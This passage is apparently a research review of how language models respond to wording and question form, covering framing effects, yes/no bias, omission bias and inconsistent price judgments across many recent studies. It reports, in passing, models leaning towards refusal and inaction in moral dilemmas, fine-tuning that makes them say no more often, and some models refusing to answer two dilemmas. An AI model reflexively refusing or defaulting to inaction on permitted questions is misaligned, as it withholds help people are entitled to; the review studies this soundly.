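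Experimenters could also ask the models, in separate sessions, what share of people they expect to choose B. Some evidence suggests that such answers are informative. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, predicted the answers well. The probabilities these models gave were fairly good measures of that degree of belief. If a model expected the same share of people to choose B under both wordings but still chose differently, its expectations could not explain the difference.

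### Gains and losses in current models

In the disease problem, the prompt fixes the odds, so expectations about other people play no part. Chandramouli and Gernand tested GPT-4.1 and five other models on similar problems in four scenarios (an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire), without letting them reason first. Each scenario appeared in both gain and loss wordings. Every model chose the sure option less often under the loss wording, with gaps ranging from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

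Paraphrases that kept the same numbers and gain or loss wording also changed the gap. Across three versions of the scenarios, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. An estimate of how sensitive a model is to gains and losses can therefore be far off if it comes from a single pair of prompts.

In other runs, the models could first read up to two, three or four cards with more detail about the options, such as their cost, timing and worst case. With up to two cards, the gap shrank in every model. With up to four, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the added details counted against the gamble. The models already took the sure option nearly every time under the gain wording, so a general push towards it would narrow the gap even if they remained just as sensitive to the wording.

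A change of wording can more easily have a partial effect on advice, because the adviser can decline to commit. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for advice on 240 high-stakes decisions, such as whether to adopt a treatment or make an investment. One prompt might give an 80% chance of success and its counterpart a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models answered yes, no or uncertain.

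The recommendation changed in 32.4% of comparisons, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common change was from uncertain under the gain wording to no under the loss wording. The share of recommendations that changed ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini. Two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed their recommendations in about a third of cases.

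Noise explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers to the same prompt differed 7.1% of the time, while answers to gain and loss versions differed 34.3% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues put both probabilities in every prompt, the share of answers that differed between gain and loss versions fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of noise.

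This remedy is useful, but it works by removing most of the difference between the prompts, along with anything a reader might infer from the choice of figure, so it doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to wording. When Zhang and colleagues instead told the models to identify both probabilities themselves and base their advice on those, the recommendation still changed in 22.8% of comparisons.

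These results are compatible with the finding by Ge and colleagues that switching between gains and losses hardly affects reasoning models, because that experiment changed the outcomes as well as the wording. Its loss versions replaced winnings with losses of the same size. One pair offered an 80% chance of winning $5,000 or a sure $3,500, and its counterpart offered an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a sure loss of $3,500. Description invariance does not require the same choice in both pairs.

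Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it switches between the gamble and the sure amount when winnings become losses, as a maximiser of average payoff would. This measure also counts the usual human pattern, taking a sure gain but gambling to avoid a sure loss, as perfectly consistent. That may partly explain their surprising result that gains and losses affected people less than they affected conversational models. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning models maximise average payoffs, but weak evidence about how they respond when only the description changes.

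### Recognising a textbook experiment

Language models have probably read about the disease problem many times in training, along with the answers people usually give. They could therefore produce a framing effect by imitating the textbook result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this by giving gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, both the disease problem and an invented problem about a logistics failure. Some prompts named the psychological experiment, while others presented the choice as a routine task.

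When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model took the sure option almost every time under both the gain and loss wordings, and the framing effect was 2 points on each problem. When the prompt named the experiment, the effect rose to 62 points on the disease problem and 79 on the invented one.

If the model were just recalling the published percentages, the effect should have been larger on the famous problem. It may instead have learned how people in framing experiments are supposed to behave, and copied that behaviour. Bose found something similar with a famous conformity experiment, in which the other participants all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. The model went along with them 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when it didn't. In some of these replies, it gave the correct answer first and then switched to the wrong one.

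Adding a single sentence to the prompt could reverse the framing effect seen in people. When the prompt named the experiment and also described the model as skeptical and independent-minded, the model took the sure option more often under the loss wording than under the gain wording, by 32 points on the disease problem and 46 on the invented one. Bose used only one problem of each kind, so the differences between them may not generalise. Giving the experiment the wrong label, for example by presenting the disease problem as a study of conformity, could test whether the model is following the label.

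Models can show framing effects even when the prompt doesn't name the experiment, as in Chandramouli and Gernand's study. The six models in that study also showed large framing effects on newly written scenarios about money, equipment and forests. The result for gpt-oss-120B may differ because that model reasons before answering, which the six models did not do.

Familiarity may still have played some part. After GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o read the cards, almost all of their remaining framing effect came from the outbreak scenario. Without it, the gap was at most 1 point for GPT-4.1 and at most 3 for GPT-4o. The outbreak scenario closely resembles the disease problem, but it is also the only one in which people die, and Chandramouli and Gernand did not separate these two explanations.

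A model can also mention psychology in its reasoning without choosing differently. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) examined 1,000 reasoning traces in which Qwen3-32B responded to tests of illusions about time. The model appealed to research or a named theory in 386 of them. It chose the option under test in 80.7% of those and in 81.7% of the other 614.

### Framing in questions about fairness

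*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) presents a method for making models' answers about social groups less dependent on wording. It first measures the problem in eight open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It defines framing disparity as a model's bias under positively worded questions minus its bias under negatively worded ones. A model that is biased in opposite directions under the two wordings can look fair on average.

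In one of the tests, BBQ, the model reads about two people from different social groups and is asked which of them fits a description. The scenario leaves out the information needed to decide, so the correct answer is always "unknown". Bias was on average twice as large with negative wording as with positive wording. On questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored −13 with positive wording and +28 with negative wording. A score of zero means no bias, and scores above zero mean the answers follow the stereotype.

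The pattern was different when the models wrote free-form replies to prompts based on stereotypes. They gave harmful replies more often when the stereotype was positive, apparently because a flattering stereotype is harder to recognise as harmful.

Some of the paired wordings in this research differ in meaning. *Framing Matters* (2026) argues that work on language models tends to confuse framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts. In one example, Lim and colleagues pair the claim that men are more rational than women with the claim that women are more emotional than men, but a person could believe either one without the other. This matters less in BBQ, where the scenario gives no grounds for choosing either person, whichever question is asked.

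Their correction has the model answer the question, rephrase it with the opposite wording, write a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revise its first answer. This takes four model calls per question. On BBQ, it reduced framing disparity by 92% and overall bias by 93% on average. A model that always answered "unknown" would score zero on both measures, so the improvement may come from greater caution rather than more consistent leanings. Fairer answers also aren't always more consistent. On the free-form prompts, other methods made harmful replies rarer overall but often left a gap between positive and negative wordings.

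### When wording causes a plain mistake

Wording can also change a model's answer to a question that involves no preference. For *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 simple comparisons, such as one of how much time two people spend on home maintenance. Six models from 2024 and 2025 had to answer whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's.

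Shafiei and colleagues measured how often models answered "more", "less" or "equal" when that answer was wrong. Even with a neutral question, most models leaned towards "more". Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave this answer in 26% of the cases where "more" was wrong, and Qwen2.5-3B in 93%. Putting one of the three words in the prompt generally made models err towards that word. The models rarely answered "equal" by mistake under the neutral wording, but the rate reached 94% in one case when the prompt contained "equal". Larger models usually made fewer of these errors, and reasoning step by step reduced them.

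Some prompts contained only a leading question, such as whether the first person spent more. Others added that this person often spends more, which is new information but doesn't affect the calculation. Both kinds shifted the answers towards the word in the prompt, so the effect does not depend on the added information. It looks much like a response-form bias, except that the prompt determines which word the model favours.

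Because each comparison has a correct answer, we can tell that the wording caused a mistake. The threshold vote has no correct choice, but its rules determine whether someone who chooses A can die, and experimenters could ask the same models that question in separate sessions. If the models that cooperate under the majority wording often answer yes, they have misunderstood the vote, and we can learn little from their choices about how they weigh their own survival against other people's.

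## Experiments that reverse the question or the default

Experimenters can also test a preference by keeping the options the same and reversing the question, so that a choice that needed a "yes" now needs a "no". A related test changes what happens if nobody acts. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) used both tests on moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of a reversed question, in which someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether they leave the call to help, and the other asks whether they stay on the call rather than help. Someone with a consistent preference should answer yes to one version and no to the other, but language models tend to answer no to both.

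### A pull towards "no" and a pull towards inaction

Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to four models current in 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and to 285 people from a representative American sample. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, as when people must save water in a drought. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. In these 13, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

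Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. People show this bias, but the models showed it more strongly. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing.

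In two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models also tended to answer "no". 404 Media reports that people's answers to everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two versions of the question. For the models, the difference ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

A bias towards inaction is easy to confuse with a bias towards answering "no", because "no" usually means inaction. If the question is "Do you quit your job?", both biases favour staying. If the question is "Do you stay in your job?", the bias towards inaction still favours staying, but the bias towards "no" favours quitting.

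Not all four models behaved alike. In an earlier draft, Cheung and colleagues identified GPT-4o as an exception to the pull towards "no". Two 2026 studies have since retested both effects on other models, many of them newer.

### Separating the verdict, the word and its position

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) investigates what pulls a model towards one answer. Suppose a prompt describes a dilemma and ends "Do you approve of this action? Answer yes or no." A model that answers "yes" may favour the action, or it may be drawn to affirming the question, to the word "yes" itself, or to the answer printed first. Huang separates these possible causes by varying each one independently and testing every combination.

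The first change replaces "approve" with "oppose". A model that favours the action should now answer "no", while the verdict, the word and the position still go together. Let p+ be the share of answers that favour the action when "yes" favours it, and p− the share that favour the same action when "no" favours it. Then

z = p+ + p− − 1

b = p+ − p−

Here z measures the model's stance after its bias towards "yes" or "no" has cancelled out. It runs from −1 (always against the action) to +1 (always for it). The bias, b, is positive if the model leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no". For example, a model that says it approves 90% of the time and says it doesn't oppose 50% of the time has p+ = 0.9 and p− = 0.5, so z and b are both 0.4. This model would seem strongly in favour of the action if asked only the first question, but undecided if asked only the second.

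A large bias limits how strong the stance can be. The formulas give z + b = 2p+ − 1 and z − b = 2p− − 1. Both values must lie between −1 and 1, so |z| + |b| cannot exceed 1.

The second change reverses the order of the answers, so the prompt asks for "no or yes". A bias towards a position then favours the other word. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of −0.74 when "yes" came first. About −0.40 of this was a bias towards "no" in either position, and about −0.33 was a bias towards whichever answer came second.

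Even then, the word "yes" always goes with the affirmative verdict. The third change therefore replaces the words with neutral labels. Some prompts use A for yes and B for no, and others reverse the labels, with both printed orders and both verbs. If a model still leans towards the same verdict whichever letter stands for it and wherever that letter appears, it has what Huang calls verdict attachment. The labels also need care, because Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgments.

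### What the crossed questions found

Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations that differed in the model or the amount of reasoning requested. Nineteen of the dilemmas came word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Each of the 1.35 million trials ran in a fresh session at a temperature of 1. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

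Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had one of the largest apparent biases, at −0.91, which came almost entirely from the word and its position. Because the absolute values of z and b can sum to at most 1, its stance in this format could average no more than 0.09 in absolute value. Its answers to a single yes/no question therefore carried almost no information about which action it favoured.

GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. Its apparent bias without reasoning was only −0.08, so it would pass an ordinary test that swaps "approve" and "oppose". But with neutral labels, its verdict attachment was +0.42. A yes/no question measures only the sum of the pulls from the verdict, the word and the position, so opposite pulls can cancel. Another possible explanation is that the labelled format creates a pull that the plain format lacks.

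Luna's verdict attachment also depends on how the experimenter reverses the question. When Huang recast the whole question, asking about one course of action and then about its alternative, the attachment shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. It therefore seems to be a reaction to the words "approve" and "oppose" rather than a general attachment to one verdict. For Haiku 4.5, recasting the question instead increased the apparent bias, from −0.74 to −0.94.

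Answering "no" to both verbs could also reflect neutrality, since a person may neither approve of an action nor oppose it. Huang has two good reasons to doubt that this explains the pull towards the word "no". A neutral model should choose a letter that stands for "no" just as often as the word itself, but the pull collapsed when arbitrary labels replaced the words. The models also nearly always chose one course of action when they could answer in their own words.

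### Yes and no outside moral dilemmas

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement a question contains. Braun (*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, 2025) tested five models for this tendency with questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. Braun concludes that in English the models instead lean towards answering "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing.

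The paper's own counts, however, show four of the models leaning towards "yes". A consistent model would say yes to exactly one of "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so half of all its answers would be "yes". In the English tasks, the four models said yes to between 60% and 65% of these questions, which is a lean of 0.20 to 0.30 in terms of Huang's b, while GPT-4o said yes to 49%. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the number of "no" answers to the second question with the number of times the model chose "void" in a neutral version, but a "no" to that question means that the clause is valid.

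The pull towards "no" in moral dilemmas doesn't extend to every kind of question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found that the rate of "yes" answers also depends heavily on the wording. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and tested both options. The models said yes to questions like "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. The rate fell to 31% when the prompt named both options first, and rose to 71% when the prompt asked "Should I go with Luna?"

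Not all of these changes are inconsistent. A model can say yes to both names if the question is only whether each is good enough, and no to both if neither is better. The effect of the word added at the end is harder to defend. Models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 27 percentage points more often than with "Luna is the better choice, right?", and 103 of the 106 models differed in this direction.

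### Susceptibility and decisiveness

A model can show a bias near zero and still be sensitive to the form of the question. As with the logit gaps discussed earlier, the same push affects a close decision more than a settled one. Huang therefore fits a curve with two parameters, one for the strength of the question's push and one for how sharply the model's answers follow its stance.

The fit needs a measure of stance that doesn't come from yes/no questions. For this, Huang asks models to rate how morally acceptable each course of action is, using several scales and wordings. The average difference between the two ratings, scaled to run from −1 to +1, is θ. The curve is then

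p+ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m)/s))

p− = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m)/s))

The susceptibility, m, is the size of the push, in the same units as θ. The decisiveness parameter, s, is smaller for a more decisive model, whose answers switch from one side to the other over a narrower range of θ.

Suppose m is −0.3, a push towards "no", and s is 0.3. In a balanced dilemma (θ = 0), p+ is 0.27 and p− is 0.73, so b is −0.46. If θ is 0.9, p+ is 0.88 and p− is 0.98, so b shrinks to −0.10. If s were 0.05, b would be almost zero in the second dilemma, even though the push is the same.

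Three configurations with small biases had little else in common. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had an estimated word susceptibility of only −0.03, and 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, so a strong push would have been easy to see. The margin of error, from −0.12 to +0.09, still allows for a modest one. Gemini 3 Flash had only three close calls, and the fit suggests a strong push towards "no" partly offset by a push towards the first answer. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the data were not enough to determine how susceptible it was.

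Decisiveness, s, describes how strongly a difference in a model's moral ratings is reflected in its verdicts before any token is sampled, so it is distinct from temperature. Every trial used a temperature of 1, yet s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. In two open-weight models whose logits Huang could read, s roughly halved when reasoning was switched on.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning reduced the largest biases, moving the apparent bias towards zero by 0.31 in Haiku 4.5, 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5.

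Reasoning did not reduce every component equally. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the pull towards a position from −0.13 to −0.02, but the pull towards a word remained. GPT-5.4-mini's apparent bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort. In Luna, more reasoning lowered the verdict attachment from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22 but left the apparent bias almost unchanged, so swapping only the verbs would not have revealed the improvement.

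A model may not reason even when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls, and Sonnet 5 produced none in 99.1%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven. A comparison between "reasoning" and "no reasoning" settings can therefore be a comparison between two sets of immediate answers.

### Three ways of asking that agree

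The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence that models have stable moral leanings. Huang compared three measures of stance: the ratings, the yes/no answers after balancing the versions (z), and decisions the models stated in their own words. For the third measure, the prompt asked what the model would do and told it not to answer with yes, no or a letter. Two other models then read each reply and recorded the chosen course of action.

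This last step appears to have been reliable, though it could have introduced new biases. Both readers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They never recorded opposite decisions for the same reply, and their few disagreements were about whether the model had made a decision.

Across the dilemmas, the free-text decisions correlated strongly with both the ratings and the balanced yes/no answers (median 0.87 for each, over 21 configurations). So a model that rates one action as more acceptable than another also tends to choose it more readily, whether it answers in its own words or through balanced yes/no questions. This is a form of procedure invariance, but only for how a model orders the dilemmas, because measures can correlate highly and still disagree about where approval turns into disapproval.

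Balancing worked less well where the bias was extreme. For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, free-text decisions correlated at 0.84 with the ratings but at only 0.70 with the balanced yes/no answers, the lowest figure in the study. The model evidently had leanings that the yes/no format obscured.

Gemini 3 Flash is an unusually clear case of a real difference in values. In one dilemma about Rwanda, its rating of +0.99 favoured the cost-benefit option almost as strongly as the scale allows, while the average across the models was −0.67. Huang checked whether the model had misread the scale, and found that it still rated the option acceptable when the scale was reversed. It also argued for the option before rating it and chose it in free text, so the form of the question can't explain the disagreement.

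The ratings varied somewhat with the scale and the phrasing, but in the median configuration only about 10% of that variation came from randomness between repeated runs. Averaging over different versions of the question is therefore much more useful than asking one version many times, which would leave most of the inconsistency in place.

These results come from 20 familiar dilemmas with fixed stories, which the models may have encountered in training. They show that a model can keep its stance when the form of the question changes, but not whether it would do so if the story changed.

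### The injured deer

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the outcomes fixed but reverses what will happen by default. In one scenario, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the prompt asks whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the prompt asks whether the driver will stop the friend.

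A model that answers yes and then no chooses to have the deer put down in both versions, and one that answers no and then yes chooses to leave it alive in both. A model that answers no twice leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second, which Lee and colleagues classify as omission bias. Two yeses also produce opposite outcomes, and they classify this pair as action bias.

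Their test, OMIT, contains 218 such pairs. Among eight models, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family, such as 11% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and 49% for the 8-billion one. Five further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had rates between 6% and 25%.

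These rates are higher than they would be for an ordinary mix of dilemmas because of how Lee and colleagues chose the scenarios. They had a language model answer 657 candidate scenarios from five philosophical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and kept a scenario only if at least two standpoints consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models showed omission bias in about 30% of the scenarios that passed this filter and about 12% of those that failed it.

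Random errors cannot explain the pattern. If a model favoured the deer's death with the same probability p in both versions, with independent errors, it would answer no to both versions and yes to both equally often, each with probability p(1 − p). Gemma 3 12B answered no to both in 55% of pairs and yes to both in only 1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered yes to both more often (23%) than no to both (6%), so its low rate of omission bias does not mean that it was consistent.

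However, a tendency to answer "no" could explain much of this result, because "no" means inaction in both versions. A model that always said "no" would score 100% for omission bias even if it did not distinguish acting from doing nothing. Inaction also always preserves the default, so OMIT doesn't separate omission bias from status quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs. *CogBias* (2026) points out that psychologists distinguish the two.

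Experimenters could test whether a bias towards the word "no" explains the result by also asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means doing nothing. There is already some reason to think the word is not the whole explanation. Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions in only 18% of OMIT's pairs, and the strong bias towards "no" that it showed in Huang's experiment would have produced far more such pairs if it had carried over to these prompts.

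### Prompts that reduce omission bias

Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that might make the models more consistent. The table shows the average results for the eight models.

| Prompt | No twice (omission bias) | Yes twice (action bias) | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
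| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |

Both prompts that increased omission bias made the model give a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that an uncertain model may start by favouring inaction and then use the rest of its reasoning to justify that answer.

The other two prompts reduced omission bias but roughly doubled action bias. Step-by-step reasoning cut Gemma 3 12B's omission bias from 55% to 10% and raised its action bias from 1% to 23%. Llama 3.1 70B, which had been the most consistent of the eight models, became less consistent under both prompts. It favoured the same outcome in 84% of pairs when it answered directly, 75% when it reasoned step by step and 79% when it stated a principle first.

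Stating a principle first also failed badly with Llama 3.1 8B, whose omission bias rose from 49% to 90%. In the other seven models, each of the two prompts left an average omission bias of about 11%.

Lee and colleagues followed 517 cases in which a model had answered no to both versions of a question. After step-by-step reasoning, 52% became consistent, 34% remained two noes and 14% changed to two yeses. In their reasoning, the models mentioned moral principles about as often when they became consistent (61%) as when they changed to two yeses (62%). A model can therefore appeal to a principle in both versions without reaching the same outcome.

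### Is it wrong to refuse to act both times?

Calling it a bias to answer no to both versions assumes that a consistent chooser cares only about the outcome. Many people reject that assumption, and it is false under some moral theories. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die might refuse to order the deer's death and also refuse to stop a friend who decides to kill it. They would be applying the same principle about their own actions in both versions.

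This assumption also influenced how Lee and colleagues chose their scenarios. When a philosophical standpoint produced two noes, they treated this as a change in the preferred outcome and did not count the standpoint as taking a side. For the contractualist standpoint, which asks what nobody could reasonably reject, they told the model not to rely on permissions that depend on who is acting. They say, however, that their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more generally that anyone trying to correct such biases must first decide which ones a model should keep.

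Some evidence suggests that models do follow a rule against causing harm. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested 15 models and found that most of them strongly rejected instrumental harm, or harming some people to help others. A model with this attitude could reasonably refuse to act in many of OMIT's scenarios.

But a rule against causing harm can justify only part of what the experiments found. Cheung and colleagues found a preference for inaction even when acting would break no moral rule. The rule also can't justify the bias towards answering "no", because a person who stays in a meeting does the same thing whether the question was "Do you leave?" or "Do you stay?" And if the models were applying a firm principle in OMIT, it is surprising that half of their double refusals changed to consistent views about the outcome when the models reasoned step by step.

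A more direct test, as with Bermúdez's defence of responding to frames, would show the model both versions together. A model that distinguishes killing from letting die should be able to defend its two answers and apply the distinction only where it is relevant. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that would let an already scheduled operation go ahead, but would not arrange the same operation if it weren't scheduled. The patient's condition, the risks and the benefits are the same in both cases. The difference between harming someone and allowing harm seems a poor reason to give that patient opposite advice, since the only question is whether the operation is good for them.

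## Experiments that compare choices, prices and stated principles

Prices give more information than a choice because they show how much better one option is than another. This makes procedure invariance harder to satisfy. If a model states the most a traveller would pay for each of two flights, and separately states how much more the traveller would pay for the better one, the third number has to equal the difference between the first two.

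*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the valuations a model makes on someone else's behalf are consistent with each other. Some recommendation systems give a language model a customer's description of what they want, ask it for numerical judgments about various items, fit a utility scale to the answers and then choose by that scale. This method assumes that a single scale can reproduce the answers.

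### Why one set of values ties the answers together

Each prompt describes a person, such as a traveller who says, "Keeping the trip short is my main priority." In a single-item question, the model reads about one flight, apartment or hotel room without a price and states the most this person would pay for it. In a pair question, it reads about two offers with prices and states how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them. The answer is positive if that price would have to rise and negative if it would have to fall.

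Suppose the person values item x at U(x) dollars, and judges an offer by its value minus its price. (Economists call this quasi-linear utility.) If v is the most the person would pay for x, then at price v they are indifferent between buying it and buying nothing:

U(x) − v = 0, so v = U(x)

Now suppose the first offer is x at price p and the second is another item, y, at price q. If r is the price change that makes the person indifferent, then

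U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p

r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

The answers to two single-item questions therefore determine what the answer to the pair question should be, whatever else is true of the values. The traveller may, for example, care a great deal about the sixth hour of a journey and hardly at all about the fifth.

For example, suppose a model's answers put the most the traveller would pay at $400 for one flight and $460 for another, and the fares are $300 and $380. The first flight is worth $100 more than it costs and the second $80 more, so the traveller should prefer the first, and the second fare would have to fall by $20 to make the flights equally attractive. But the model's answer to the pair question is that the second fare could rise by $30. The two results are $50 apart, about 15% of the average fare, and they favour different flights. If the answer to the pair question had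 been that the second fare must fall by $5, the results would still be inconsistent, but both would favour the first flight.

The answers to pair questions also constrain one another. If switching from flight A to flight B is worth $30 to the traveller, and switching from B to C is worth $20, then switching from A to C must be worth $50.

### Many inconsistencies, few reversals

Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions, 60 about single items and 240 about pairs. They asked each question 15 times in separate sessions and averaged the answers. They sorted the questions into nine groups, one for each combination of three markets (flights, apartments and hotels) and three customer descriptions. For each group, they found the dollar values that best reproduced the model's average answers, and tested whether the remaining errors were larger than chance would produce.

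Five of the six models failed in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The table shows how often specific answers conflicted.

| Model | Single-item and pair answers inconsistent | Single-item and pair answers favour different offers | Direct and step-by-step pair answers inconsistent | Direct and step-by-step pair answers favour different offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 13% | 69% | 4% |
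| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 8% | 53% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 2% | 39% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65% | 4% | 40% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 10% | 55% | 2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 42% | 2% | 6% | 0% |

Chance alone would make only about 5% of the comparisons look inconsistent, so inconsistency is clearly common. Preference reversals are uncommon, though. Ford and colleagues found 19 in 288 comparisons between single-item and pair answers, counting a reversal only if the two results favoured different offers, each by more than chance would explain.

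Qwen's answers apparently varied so much between runs that real inconsistencies were hard to detect, so its low percentages don't show that it is the most consistent model. For the apartment hunter who mainly wanted a low rent, the best-fitting values typically missed Qwen's average answers by $67 a month, an error that could have been due to chance. The equivalent error for Claude Opus 4.8 was only $28, but that was too large to be due to chance.

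Larger inconsistency also doesn't reliably mean more preference reversals. In the hotel questions, the typical error was between 19% and 45% of the average price, depending on the model, compared with 2% to 6% for flights and apartments. But preferences reversed in only one of the 72 hotel comparisons, compared with 12 of the 108 flight comparisons. The hotel rooms had ratings of 0.5, 2.8 or 5 stars and cost $100, $550 or $1,000 a night, so one offer was probably often so much better that even a large error didn't change the ranking.

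Small errors can add up when a comparison has many steps. In a separate test, Ford and colleagues split a change, such as a longer journey, into as many as 16 steps and asked the models about each one. For GPT-OSS 120B, the total across the steps differed from its direct answer by 8% of the average price with two steps and by 36% with 16. The error grew in all six models, although the test covered only four such changes.

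Some of the inconsistency might arise because the test assumes that only value minus price matters. A renter who cannot spend more than $2,500 a month may give that figure as the most they would pay for either of two apartments, even though they would pay $200 extra for the one they prefer if both were cheap. The test would wrongly count these answers as inconsistent. One apartment description mentions a budget, but no flight description sets a spending limit, and the flight answers were often inconsistent too.

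Ford and colleagues did not ask people the questions. People's prices and choices also conflict, as the experiments with bets showed, so we don't know whether the models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for. We also don't know which of two conflicting answers is closer to what the customer wants. Working out prices from a model's choices may not avoid the problem. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) did this for hotel rooms, and its estimates varied widely when the questions were paraphrased.

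### How much can noise explain?

Choices and valuations can conflict even if preferences are stable. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue this about people in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. In their model, each person places a fixed value on a gamble, but random errors affect both their choices and the values they state. These errors average zero in both tasks but can be larger in one than in the other.

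Suppose someone values a gamble at $40 and can have $45 for certain instead. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10 in choices and $5 in stated values, this person will take the $45 in 69% of choices but value the gamble at less than $45 in 84% of valuations. The percentages differ even though the preference is the same. In the data that O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed, choices were about twice as variable as valuations.

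If the errors are symmetric, as they are here, the percentages of one person's choices and valuations that favour the sure sum must be on the same side of 50%. This need not hold for a group. Imagine that 60% of people prefer the sure sum and always choose it, but their valuations are so erratic that only 55% of them favour it. The other 40% prefer the gamble and their valuations always favour it, but their choices are so erratic that they take the sure sum 45% of the time. Overall, 78% of choices favour the sure sum but only 33% of valuations do, even though nobody's preference has changed. Lichtenstein and Slovic did not allow for this when they tested the noise hypothesis, because they assumed that everyone had the same error rate in each task.

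O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. Even under assumptions that rule out mixtures like the one above, they could not reject stable preferences in 80% of the earlier experiments and 88% of the newer ones. But these tests are weak because they use only the overall percentages. The newer experiments also recorded each person's choices and valuations. When O'Donoghue and colleagues used this information and assumed normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of experiments. Choices were more cautious than valuations in roughly half the sets and less cautious in the rest. The rejections could also mean that the assumption of normal distributions is wrong.

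This argument does little to explain the inconsistent prices in Ford and colleagues' experiment, which compared average dollar amounts rather than percentages of choices. Errors that average zero affect how often answers fall above a threshold, but they don't shift the average answer. With fifteen answers per question, the averages still contain some noise, which the tests account for.

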